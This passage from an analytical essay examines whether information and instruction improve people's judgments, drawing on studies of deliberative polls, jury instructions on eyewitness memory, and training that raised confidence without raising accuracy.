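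When participants answered for the second time, they had all received the same invitation and briefing materials, but each half had discussed only one of the two issues. The researchers measured preference for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing over local control on an index from −1 to 1. People who had just discussed revenue sharing had moved 0.313 towards sharing, while people who had discussed the airport had moved 0.012 away from it. The airport group then discussed revenue sharing too, and by the end of the weekend they had moved 0.318 towards sharing.

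Discussion made less difference to views on the airport. Support for expansion fell by 0.168 among those who had discussed it and by 0.085 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about the airport, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two issues.

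Knowledge followed a similar pattern. By the second questionnaire, scores on two factual questions about revenue sharing had risen 40.4 percentage points among people who discussed it first, compared with 6.3 points among people who had discussed the airport. Farrar and colleagues conclude that factual information plays a major part in changing participants' views.

The random order shows that the session taught people facts and changed their views, but not that the facts changed their views. Participants also heard neighbours' stories and experts' positions, and either could have changed their views while the facts raised their test scores. The gains in knowledge also don't match the changes in views well. When the people who had started with the airport turned to revenue sharing, they gained 18.8 points of knowledge, less than half of what the others had gained, yet their views moved just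 as far. This is only a hint, because the test had two questions and the later period included an extra session on both issues.

A stronger test would vary the facts and keep the discussion the same, for example by leaving the figures on prison populations out of half the booklets. Experiments that separate the effects of a deliberative poll's parts seem to be rare. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites the New Haven experiment and one other, by Sandefur and colleagues in 2022.

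### Europolis and the missing effect of knowledge

In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change for the Europolis poll. A comparison group of 729 people stayed at home and answered the same questions in April and August. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) used the two groups to separate the effect of the event from changes that were happening anyway. The comparison is not fully random, because invitees could decline and those who came were already more favorable to immigration.

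Between April and August, participants' average score on a pro-immigration index from 0 to 10 rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the average for a comparison group who had stayed at home went from 5.08 to 5.10. Support for fighting climate change even at the economy's expense rose from 5.87 to 6.32 among participants and from 5.56 to 5.80 in the comparison group, so the raw figures suggest that about half the participants' shift on climate might have happened without the event. After adjusting for people's starting views and backgrounds, Sanders estimated the effect of attending at just under 0.4 points on each issue. The Manchester poll had no comparison group, so nobody can subtract the change that might have happened anyway from its results.

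Participants also did better on a six-question knowledge quiz, while the comparison group barely improved. Yet when Sanders tested whether participants who learned more also changed their views more, knowledge gain had no statistically significant effect on any of eight attitudes, including several towards the EU itself. The effect was closest to significant for how many policy areas people wanted the EU to decide on and for their general opinion of the EU. In each case, chance alone would produce an estimate that large about 6 times in 100.

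He also tried final knowledge, the measure from Manchester, and got almost identical results. Its only significant effect was that better-informed participants came to rate immigration as a less important problem. The quality of discussion, the influence of the small group and the help people reported receiving from experts or documents explained little more. Across all of these, he found about as many significant effects as chance would produce. He could not explain why participants' views had changed, although he suspected that the organisers' own outlook might have influenced them.

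His result does not prove that learning was irrelevant. He compared what participants knew in April with what they knew in August, more than two months after the event. A participant could have learned a figure in Brussels, changed her mind because of it and forgotten it by August.

Learning can also move people in opposite directions. Sanders raises this possibility, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller's finding that knowledge can reinforce existing attitudes. Suppose two participants learn what it would cost to cut emissions. One cares most about jobs and turns against the policy, while the other cares most about nature and decides the cost is acceptable. Both changed their views because of what they learned, but the changes cancel out, so the average effect of learning is zero. Smets and Isernia found that predispositions shaped how views changed at Europolis, in ways that differed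 by issue. In *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, Luskin and Mohanty use the same data to examine a more relevant question, whether learning alters how closely people's views on climate and immigration depend on their underlying values.

Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, also looked beyond averages to *attitude constraint*, the consistency of a person's attitudes with one another. Someone who comes to believe that prison hardens criminals should, other things being equal, want fewer petty thieves sent there. If learning helps people work out what follows from their beliefs, their attitudes should become more consistent even when the group's average doesn't change. But greater consistency doesn't prove that people learned, since a participant can also become more consistent by adopting all the opinions of one impressive speaker.

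### Persuasion by other participants

The studies in Manchester and Brussels measured the people in each small group but not what they said to one another. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analysed transcripts of an online poll from January 2004, in which Americans discussed Iraq, trade and other national issues by voice chat in five one-hour sessions. He used software and 14 human coders to record who addressed whom and whether they gave reasons, for 264 people in 15 groups. Nearly 90 per cent of remarks addressed to a particular person included some justification, compared with 69 per cent of remarks to the whole group.

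He then counted how many justified remarks each participant had received from people more liberal than her on an issue, and how many from people more conservative. On all four issues he could test, each remark from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative participants were associated with conservative shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points each, on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of view on an issue, whether he measured knowledge with the whole 31-question test or only the questions about that issue.

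The test was not ideal for showing whether learning changes people's views, because twenty-four of its questions asked where candidates stood on policies. Knowing that a candidate opposes free trade gives people little reason to oppose it themselves. Westwood also points out that these were well-known, partisan issues on which many people already had firm views. Other deliberative polls often concern obscure questions, on which participants start with little knowledge and may form an opinion as they learn.

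His estimates of persuasion have a weakness similar to the artefact in Manchester. A participant who starts out very conservative will hear mostly from people more liberal than she is. If her first answer was extreme partly by chance, her second will probably be more liberal anyway. Liberal remarks and liberal shifts would then go together even if nobody persuaded anyone. Westwood adjusted for party and for a person's distance from her group's typical view, but not for whether she was to the left or right of it. Participants also chose whom to address, and they may have picked people who already seemed wavering. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a separate statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomised experiment. They too found that participants persuade one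 another.

Learning and persuasion overlap. If a neighbour explains that her brother came out of prison with worse friends than he had going in, a participant has learned something that a quiz won't measure. Luskin and colleagues wanted to show the effect of learning "in the broadest of senses", including new perspectives, but they could measure only facts. The distinction still matters to organisers, because they can check a booklet for mistakes before they send it out but cannot check what participants will tell one another.

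### The view a person would hold if she knew everything

Suppose an experiment did prove that facts caused a change of view. It still would not prove that the new view was better. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, define the standard that such a claim would need. A person's *full-consideration attitude* is the one she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and they take it to be the attitude that best fits her own values and interests. If A is her present position on a scale from 0 to 1 and A\* is her full-consideration attitude, then the appropriateness of her present position is

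1 − |A − A\*|

Suppose her support for stricter punishment falls from 0.6 to 0.5 over a weekend. The appropriateness of her view has risen from 0.7 to 0.8 if A\* is 0.3, but fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 if A\* is 0.7. Her answers on the two questionnaires are the same in either case, so they can't show which change occurred.

Nobody can observe A\*, as Luskin, Sood and colleagues acknowledge. They assume it exists and use it only as a concept. Political scientists have tried to simulate such attitudes from surveys by estimating what ill-informed people would think if they answered like well-informed people of similar background. The problem from Manchester recurs here, because the well informed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey doesn't record. Experts can't supply A\* either, because it depends on each person's own values. Two people could know everything about sentencing and still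 disagree because one cares more about retribution and the other about rehabilitation.

Learning a little also doesn't necessarily move people closer to A\*, the attitude they would hold after full consideration. A participant might learn that Britain imprisons more people than its neighbours and become more lenient, then learn something about reoffending that makes her stricter than she was at the start. If the weekend ends before she learns the second fact, she goes home further from A\* than when she arrived. Luskin and colleagues accept that more information could reverse the direction of change, and claim only that their participants became more like ideal citizens than they had been. A person may not even have a single A\*, since learning the same facts in a different order might lead her to a different attitude.

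Researchers can defend the more modest claim that a person's view now rests on fewer false beliefs, which they can test with factual questions. In Manchester, for example, far more participants knew how heavily Britain used prison by the time they gave their final opinion on it. That is a reason to take their opinion more seriously, though it could still be wrong.

### What participants notice about their own learning

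Organisers can also ask participants whether they learned anything and whether it changed their minds. Knobloch and Gastil (2021), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, analysed such answers from fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews held in the United States between 2010 and 2018. In each review, 20 to 24 citizens spent four or five days studying a proposal due for a public vote, then wrote a summary for other voters. Participants who found the process rigorous and respectful were more satisfied with it and more likely to feel that they had learned enough to reach a good decision. Their views of the process were less strongly linked to whether they reported changing their opinions.

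Feeling that one has learned enough to decide well is closer to confidence than to knowledge. Participants rated both the process and their own learning, so those who enjoyed the week may have rated both highly. They also could not notice facts that never came up. Knobloch and Gastil cite laboratory research in which groups dwelt on information every member already had, while individuals kept back facts only they knew, and the groups sometimes chose badly as a result. Knobloch and Gastil expect this to happen less in citizen forums, which supply evidence and train people to share it, but they still consider participants' own ratings an incomplete measure of how well a group analysed an issue.

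People may not know that their views have changed. Hellquist (2023), in *On Deliberators' Awareness of Attitude Transformation*, compared the changes of mind that participants in two Swedish citizen dialogues reported with the changes their answers showed. The results suggest that people are more aware of changing their minds in a heated discussion of a specific choice than in a calmer search for consensus on a broad subject. Hellquist treats this as tentative because there were only 24 respondents.

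Hellquist also describes an earlier study by Mugny and Perez, in which people who opposed decriminalising abortion took part in a dialogue about it. They kept their position on abortion but became more favourable to contraception, which nobody had explicitly mentioned. If asked afterwards whether the discussion had changed their minds, they could honestly have said no.

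## Do jurors taught about eyewitness memory judge testimony better?

Researchers who test lessons on eyewitness memory can check whether verdicts follow the quality of the evidence, which the organisers of a deliberative poll cannot do. Their experiments also concern a serious kind of error. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) cites a US registry of 3,676 exonerations since 1989, of which 995 involved a mistaken identification.

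The usual experiment divides mock jurors into four groups. Two see a trial with a strong identification and two see the same trial with a weak one, and one group in each pair also gets a lesson about eyewitness memory. Suppose untaught jurors convict 50 per cent of the time when the identification is strong and 40 per cent when it is weak, a gap of 10 points. If taught jurors convict 55 and 20 per cent of the time, the gap grows to 35 points and sensitivity has improved. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of the lesson depends on the quality of the evidence. If taught jurors instead convict 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the gap is still 10 points and the lesson has only made them more reluctant to convict. Psychologists who study juries call this change of criterion *scepticism*.

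Experimenters need to test jurors on both strong and weak evidence to tell whether instruction improves their judgment. In an early experiment by Katzev and Wishart, a short instruction raised the number of not-guilty votes before deliberation. But the legal scholar Leverick points out in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence* that all the jurors saw the same weak case, so the result cannot show whether they had learned to tell weak evidence from strong.

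### The Telfaire instruction

The most common warning in American courts comes from a 1972 case, *United States v. Telfaire*. The judge asks jurors to consider how long the witness saw the offender, from how far away and in what light, and whether the identification came from the witness's own memory. Critics whom Leverick cites object that the warning lists these factors without explaining how they affect memory, and that it seems to imply that confident witnesses are accurate.

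The psychologist Edith Greene tested this instruction in 1988, in experiments that *Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995) describes in detail. In the first, 127 students watched a video of a trial over a bottle thrown in a bar. In the strong version, the barmaid had a clear view of the defendant, who sat near her under a light. In the weak version, the room was dim and something partly blocked her view. After half an hour's discussion, 42 per cent of the students who had not heard the instruction convicted on the strong evidence, compared with 6.5 per cent of those who had. (Other accounts give 41 and 7.) On the weak evidence, 3 per cent of each group convicted.

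The instruction appeared to make jurors worse at telling a good view from a bad one, but this may be because convictions on the weak evidence had almost no room to fall. If the students were evenly divided, each group had about 32 members, so 3 per cent is one person. If the weak case had been slightly stronger, the instruction might have lowered convictions there too, and the result would look like general scepticism.

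Leverick's more basic objection is that even the strong evidence was poor. Asked whether the defendant threw the bottle, the barmaid said only that he "might have done so". The prosecution had no other evidence, so jurors who acquitted him were arguably right.

Greene then rewrote the instruction in plainer language, added findings about stress, confidence and fair line-ups, and tested it on 139 people waiting for jury duty at a courthouse in Washington State. After discussion, 35 per cent of those who had heard no instruction convicted on the strong evidence. The figure was also 35 per cent for those who had heard the old instruction, but zero for those who had heard the new one. Jurors who heard the new instruction knew more about eyewitness memory than the others, but this knowledge only made them less likely to convict. Greene used the same trial, so Leverick's objection applies here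 too.

Greene also sent the two versions to judges. Of those who assessed the new one, 62.5 per cent expected it to be very or extremely effective at conveying the legal concepts, compared with 23.4 per cent of those who assessed the old one. Jurors did understand the new version better, so the judges' confidence that it would convey the concepts was reasonable, but conveying a concept to jurors is easier than getting them to apply it to a particular witness.

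Other tests of the Telfaire instruction gave mixed results. Cutler and his colleagues found no clear effect on verdicts. Zemba and Geiselman found that students who heard the warning both before and after the witness convicted 54 per cent of the time, twice as often as students who heard it only afterwards. Neither group responded much to how well the witness had seen the robber. Cutler and Penrod averaged four experiments and found that uninstructed jurors convicted 46 per cent of the time when the witness had a good view and 22 per cent when she had a poor one. Instructed jurors convicted 29 and 23 per cent of the time, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 6. Greene's two experiments account for much of that drop.

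### New Jersey's longer lesson

In 2011 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Henderson* that jurors needed more help judging eyewitness testimony, and in July 2012 the state's courts released much fuller guidance for them, the *Henderson instruction*. The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and can go wrong when a witness sees an event, retains it or recalls it. The judge then explains the factors that matter in the case. Some are *witnessing conditions*, such as stress, a visible weapon, a brief view, distance, bad light or a culprit wearing a hat. Others are *identification conditions*, which the police control, such as whether the suspect stood out in the line-up, whether it included at least six people, and whether the officer running it knew which one was the suspect.

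Many psychologists approved of the instructions. Barry Scheck, a director of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instructions would "revolutionize the way that juries scrutinize identification evidence".

The judge tells jurors that a witness's confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy, which now looks too simple. Helm and Chen cite a later analysis of 15 studies which suggests that, under good conditions, witnesses who are at least 90 per cent confident are right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for those who are at most 20 per cent confident. According to Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it simple*, a witness's confidence is informative straight after the line-up but not in the courtroom months later. The New Jersey instruction might therefore lead jurors to wrongly discount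 a confident choice from a fair line-up.

### Fewer convictions but no better discrimination

Papailiou and colleagues tested the instruction on 335 people recruited online. They watched a video, about 35 minutes long, of a man's trial for robbing and murdering a shop cashier. The case depended on one woman who had picked him out from photographs. In the strong version of the identification, the officer showing her eight photographs did not know who the suspect was and warned her that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed her five photographs without that warning, and confirmed her choice afterwards. The versions differed on ten such points, and the New Jersey text covers the principles behind them. Half the participants heard that text, and the others heard a shorter one, modelled on Florida's, with general questions such as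 whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

Among jurors given the standard text, 26 per cent convicted when the identification was strong and 23 per cent when it was weak. Among those given the New Jersey text, 12 per cent convicted when it was strong and 9 per cent when it was weak. The conviction rate was 14 percentage points lower with the New Jersey text in both cases, so the gap between strong and weak identifications stayed at 3 points.

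The formulas for d′ and c can separate the two effects if a guilty verdict on the strong identification counts as a hit and one on the weak identification as a false alarm. For the standard instruction,

d′ = z(0.26) − z(0.23) = −0.64 + 0.74 = 0.10

c = −½ (−0.64 − 0.74) = 0.69

For the New Jersey instruction, d′ is 0.17 and c is 1.26. Jurors became much more reluctant to convict but hardly any better at telling a good identification procedure from a bad one. Here, d′ measures how strongly verdicts respond to the quality of the evidence, not how well jurors separate the guilty from the innocent.

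The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. Each group had 80 to 88 members, so by a rough calculation the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The best estimate is no improvement, but the instruction could have widened the gap by 10 points undetected.

Participants also rated their confidence in their verdicts and their understanding of the judge's instructions from 1 to 6. Average confidence was between 4.6 and 4.8 in all four groups, and average understanding was between 5.5 and 5.6. So the lesson changed many verdicts without making jurors more or less confident. Jurors who heard the New Jersey text also rated their understanding highly but still treated the two identifications almost alike, so these ratings don't show whether jurors could use what they had heard.

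### Perceptions, deliberation and experts

Later experiments on the original text were no more encouraging. In *Henderson Instructions*, Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017) showed 468 adults a simulated trial, varying the witnessing and identification conditions. The instruction changed how jurors perceived the identification but not their verdicts, and overall it made them more sceptical. Perceptions can change without changing verdicts because a verdict has only two values. A juror who already has a reasonable doubt may come to trust the witness even less and still vote to acquit.

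Real jurors also talk to one another, and one might remember a point the others missed. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021) therefore had 79 juries of five to nine people watch a re-enacted trial for attempted rape and deliberate. The instruction didn't affect the verdicts of individual jurors or of juries. With or without it, juries convicted more often when the police had followed good procedures, but also when witnessing conditions were poor, such as when a weapon was present. Juries discussed police procedures and witnessing conditions more when these were poor, so they had noticed at least some of the problems.

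A court can also let a psychologist teach the jury about eyewitness memory. Cutler and Penrod concluded in 1995 that expert testimony was a better safeguard than instructions from the judge, but the evidence since then is less clear. Leverick cites Martire and Kemp's review of 24 experiments, in which some experts improved jurors' sensitivity and others only made jurors more doubtful. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) tested both methods on 452 people divided among 20 versions of a trial. The expert lowered convictions regardless of the quality of the evidence, while no version of the instruction changed verdicts. As in the jury study, jurors already responded to police procedure without being taught about it, and neither method helped them judge witnessing conditions. With only about 23 people per version, this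 experiment too could have missed a moderate effect.

### Lessons that did improve sensitivity

The clearest success is a slide lesson called the I-I-Eye, short for "interview-identification-eyewitness". Richard Wise, a lawyer and psychologist, devised the method. Users ask, in order, whether the police interviewed the witness properly, whether they ran a fair line-up, and how well the witness could see. If the police procedures were seriously biased, users should assume that the testimony is inaccurate unless viewing conditions were unusually good or other evidence strongly supports it.

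The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013) describes a test on 293 psychology students, who viewed 24 slides and then read a 27-page transcript of a murder trial. The slides covered either the I-I-Eye method, a juror's general duties, or five factors that the US Supreme Court had listed in an earlier case. Among students taught the I-I-Eye method, 55 per cent convicted when the identification was strong and 16 per cent when it was weak. Among those taught a juror's duties, 30 per cent convicted in both cases. Among those taught the Supreme Court's factors, 27 per cent convicted when the identification was strong and 36 per cent when it was weak. Students taught the I-I-Eye method also gave better reasons, citing the interview and the line-up, while the others were more likely to complain about missing fingerprints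 or blood, which the transcripts never mentioned.

This lesson made jurors more willing to convict when the identification was good, which a general warning would not do. But the test closely matched the lesson, because the slides stressed police procedure and the two transcripts differed only on eleven points of police procedure. In both, the witness had watched the robber for two minutes in a well-lit shop. A student could do well by applying the lesson's main rule, and the experiment does not show whether students would have noticed if the witness had only glimpsed the robber in the dark. The slides did include factors that were irrelevant to the case, so students had to work out which ones applied.

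Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues (2022) found a smaller benefit in *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision-making*, which reports two experiments with more than 320 people each. An active version of the I-I-Eye lesson worked no better than the passive one. The lesson helped jurors recognise strong cases but was not particularly effective when the evidence was weak. This is a serious limitation because the lesson is meant to prevent wrongful convictions, so it needs to work in weak cases.

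Angela Jones used features of the I-I-Eye to improve the New Jersey instruction. In her dissertation, *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*, Jones (2015) explains that she condensed the instruction, added prompts about how each factor affects accuracy, and made it general instead of tailoring it to the case. In *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, Jones and Penrod (2018) report that the modified version made jurors more sensitive to witnessing conditions than no instruction did, while the original had no effect. This partly fills the gap left by the I-I-Eye experiment, although Jones and Penrod wanted more research before any court adopted the modified version.

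Asking jurors to rate the evidence before they choose a verdict might also help, but two dissertations that Penrod supervised had conflicting results. Jones found that her modified text worked equally well whether jurors rated the evidence before or after the verdict. Berman (2015), in *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, found the greatest sensitivity among jurors who heard about all the eyewitness factors and rated the evidence first.

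Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, designed a "training direction" for English courts. In it, the judge describes research on false memories, gives examples and explains how they arise, for instance when someone recognises a face but forgets where they saw it. In an online experiment, 411 British adults read a short account of a killing in a street fight. In the strong version, two witnesses independently named the defendant straight away. In the weak version, the first witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the second only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version said they would acquit.

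The training direction raised the share of people who knew that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen elsewhere from 48.6 to 70.9 per cent. It reduced guilty verdicts on the weak evidence from 41.2 to 23.5 per cent and left those on the strong evidence almost unchanged, at 73.3 per cent compared with 72.1. A good lesson should produce this pattern, but there is only weak support for a real difference between the two effects. If the direction had the same effect on verdicts in both cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10 times in 100.

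| Experiment | Lesson | Guilty on strong evidence | Guilty on weak evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, first experiment | None | 42% | 3% | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| | Telfaire | 6.5% | 3% | 0.37 | 1.70 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| | Henderson | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| The Jury Expert | Jury duty | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| | I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
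| Helm | None | 72.1% | 41.2% | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| | Training direction | 73.3% | 23.5% | 1.34 | 0.05 |

Each row can be compared only with the other row from the same experiment, because each team defined strong and weak evidence in its own way. Greene's d′ values are also unreliable because they depend on a conviction rate of 3 per cent in small groups. The Henderson instruction mainly raised c, while the I-I-Eye and Helm's direction mainly raised d′. The Telfaire instruction raised c but lowered d′ by even more, though d′ may have fallen only because convictions on the weak evidence were already too low to drop much further.

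Instructions may also help only when the difference between strong and weak identifications is large. Jones, Bergold and Penrod varied eight eyewitness factors one at a time in two experiments, and neither the factors nor the instructions influenced jurors. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to make an identification extremely good or extremely poor. They may not help jurors weigh a real case with fair light, a decent line-up and one leading question.

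### Why some lessons spread doubt

A juror may learn that stress harms memory without learning how much stress is too much. The New Jersey text refers to "high levels of stress" and "brief or fleeting contact" but sets no thresholds. A juror who is unsure whether a case meets one may discount the witness to be safe. Papailiou and colleagues think this explains their own result only in part, at best, because their two versions differed on plain matters of fact. For example, the judge told jurors that a line-up should include at least six photographs, and the witness had seen five in one version and eight in the other.

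Length may also explain the New Jersey instruction's effect. It took about 15 minutes to read aloud, compared with about 5 for the standard one. In a trial lasting little more than half an hour, that much time on the failings of memory could alarm anyone. In a 25-hour trial it would take up 1 per cent of the time, and the effect might disappear. But Greene's rewritten instruction fits on a page and still eliminated convictions on the strong evidence, and Zemba and Geiselman's students heard the Telfaire warning twice and convicted more often. Length may matter more because it makes a lesson hard to use. Jones's successful version was condensed, and Lockamyeir and colleagues found that simple directives from an expert helped people discount courtroom confidence better than extracts from the New Jersey text did.

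Papailiou and colleagues also suggest that jurors take the judge's long warning about eyewitnesses as a hint that she doubts this one. A juror who trusts the judge can then dismiss the witness without checking the line-up against the list. Earlier work by Cutler and his colleagues fits this idea. When an expert testified for one side, jurors became more sensitive to the quality of the identification. When the court appointed the expert, they became more sceptical of the identification whatever its quality. Cutler and his colleagues reasoned that people scrutinise a partisan source more carefully and accept a neutral one at face value. If so, an educator's authority can undermine the lesson, because learners may rely on it instead of evaluating the evidence themselves.

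The I-I-Eye result fits too, since students saw the slides before the trial and had no reason to think they came from a judge. Jones's decision to make her instruction general also fits, because a warning that would be the same in any case reveals little about this one. The direct test would be to have a judge present the I-I-Eye and someone outside the trial present the New Jersey text. Papailiou and colleagues predict that swapping the presenters would swap the results.

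Helm's experiment is the closest to such a test, and it counts against the hint as a full explanation. Her training direction came from the judge, yet it did not reduce convictions on strong evidence. She attributes its success partly to timing, because jurors build a story as they hear the evidence, and a lesson given afterwards has to change a story they already believe. But another group in her experiment heard a basic warning from the judge, also before the evidence, and their verdicts did not change significantly. This suggests that the content of the training mattered, particularly the explanations and examples that let a juror recognise the same problem in the case before her. Helm acknowledges that the basic warning may have had an effect too small for her study to detect. She also designed the explanation and the weak case around the same kind of memory error, so it is unclear how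 well the lesson would help jurors recognise other errors.

### Is general scepticism good enough?

An instruction that only makes jurors doubtful may still be worth having. Papailiou and colleagues quote the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiment, convictions fell by 14 points on both kinds of evidence. Suppose they would fall by the same amount for guilty and innocent defendants, that a share *p* of defendants in such cases are innocent, and that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. The instruction then does more good than harm if

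10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when *p* is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true share among defendants whose trials depend on a single eyewitness. Still, the threshold is low enough that a supporter of the instruction need not be embarrassed by its failure to improve sensitivity. She would have to admit, though, that it works by raising the standard of proof for one type of evidence, which legislators might prefer to do openly.

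Papailiou and colleagues propose that the judge read the existing warnings about line-ups only when the police handled the line-up poorly. Going by the results of their experiment, jurors would then convict 26 per cent of the time on the strong identification, without the warnings, and 9 per cent of the time on the weak one, with them. That gives a d′ of 0.70, up from 0.10 under the standard text. But the gain would come from the judge sorting the identifications before she instructed the jurors, and it would depend on her sorting them correctly.

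### Real witnesses

Scripted trials cannot show whether a lesson protects innocent defendants more than guilty ones. A few researchers have therefore staged or filmed a crime, asked real witnesses to identify the culprit, and shown their testimony to mock jurors. The researchers then know which witnesses were right. In Martire and Kemp's experiment, which Leverick describes, jurors judged correctly 63.6 per cent of the time, and neither an instruction nor an expert made a significant difference. Leverick gives this result little weight because the groups were very small and every witness had watched the crime under the same conditions, so jurors had little to judge by except the witness's manner and confidence.

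Skalon and Beaudry (2020), in *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence in sensitizing jurors*, varied whether the police procedure was suggestive. They showed each of 232 people the recorded identification and testimony of one of 16 genuine eyewitnesses. Jurors were more likely to believe accurate witnesses than inaccurate ones, unless the procedure had been suggestive. Instructions from the Australian state of Victoria did not improve their judgment. After a suggestive procedure, jurors who read the instructions were more willing to believe the witness, the opposite of what the court intended.

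Helm and Chen asked 487 Americans to judge four identifications each, made by people who had watched a video of a laptop theft. Half of the identifications were correct. Participants believed 78 per cent of the correct identifications and 37 per cent of the false ones, a d′ of about 1.1. Here, d′ measures how well they told correct identifications from false ones. Some participants first read a traditional warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read figures for how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence. Neither text significantly improved accuracy. The warning seemed to make people slightly more doubtful of both correct and false identifications, as it had in many scripted trials.

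All the lessons in these three experiments were conventional instructions, short texts or expert testimony, so an I-I-Eye lesson might do better with real witnesses. Until someone tests that, the best results for teaching jurors come from experiments in which researchers wrote the evidence themselves. Helm and Chen found that people were surer of their judgment when they correctly believed an accurate witness than when they wrongly doubted one. When the identification was false, people who correctly doubted the witness were no surer than those who believed her, so confident jurors in such a case would be no more likely to be right than hesitant ones.

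## When does training make people surer but no more accurate?

The New Jersey instruction changed jurors' verdicts but not their confidence. In other situations, people learn something about a case and feel surer of their judgment, but judge no better than before, or worse.

### A case history in four parts

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the best-known example in 1965. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, he asked 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates to read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man, in four parts. The first part gave little more than the facts that Kidd was a war veteran and worked for a floral decorating studio. The others covered his childhood, school and college, and the army and afterwards. After each part, the participants answered the same questions about him and estimated the probability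 that each answer was right. Each question had five options, so guessing would average 20 per cent correct.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |

The judges' overconfidence rose from 7 to 25 percentage points. If they had all stated the average confidence for every answer, their Brier score would have worsened from about 0.20 to 0.26, even though they got slightly more answers right. Their final score would have been better, at 0.21, if they had given the same answers but stated 20 per cent confidence each time. The psychologists did no better than the students, but there were only eight psychologists, so Oskamp could have missed a modest difference.

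The test was very hard, and people tend to overestimate their performance on difficult tasks (Moore and Healy, 2008, *The Trouble with Overconfidence*). That could explain why Oskamp's judges were too sure, but not why the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew, since the questions stayed the same. A more serious problem is that no group answered the questions four times without reading anything new, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions again.

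Later work makes that explanation less likely. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three studies in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. Collins, in *Additional information*, describes a similar result for racehorse handicappers. As they received more facts about each horse, up to 40, their confidence rose from 24 per cent to over 30 per cent, while their accuracy stayed at 17 per cent.

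Extra information can even reduce accuracy. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score. Half the participants also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans surer and less accurate, because they gave less weight to the statistics and picked familiar teams even when the statistics favored the opponent. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names won less money but still believed the names had helped. This is better evidence than Oskamp's because a comparison group saw everything except the names.

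### Police lessons in spotting liars

Oskamp's judges received facts about a case but no instruction in how to judge it. Kassin and Fong (1999) tested the effect of such instruction in *I'm Innocent!*. They had 16 people either commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or do something similar but innocent. Interrogators then questioned these suspects on video, and every suspect had an incentive to deny involvement. Forty students watched the videos and judged who was lying. Some had first studied videotapes and written materials from the Reid Technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation that many American police officers learn. The trained students were less accurate than the others, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments.

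Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, estimate that the training lowered accuracy by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would outscore only about a quarter of the untrained ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on 40 students, and the true loss could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.30 standard deviations. Kassin (2006), in *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, reports that the training also lowered students' threshold for judging suspects guilty.

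These were students given a condensed lesson, so Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, tested whether real detectives would do better. They showed the same recordings to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario. Each watched eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The investigators were no more accurate than trained or untrained students, but they were more confident than both groups and more inclined to call suspects liars. Kassin reports that, among the investigators, experience and special training correlated with a stronger bias towards guilt but not with greater accuracy. The training may not have caused the bias, since suspicious officers may be the ones who sign up for courses.

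The 2002 paper probably reuses the students from Kassin and Fong's 1999 experiment. It compares the police with 20 trained and 20 untrained students, the same total as in that experiment. The finding about police is new, but if the students are the same, the finding that the lesson harmed students' judgment still rests on one small sample.

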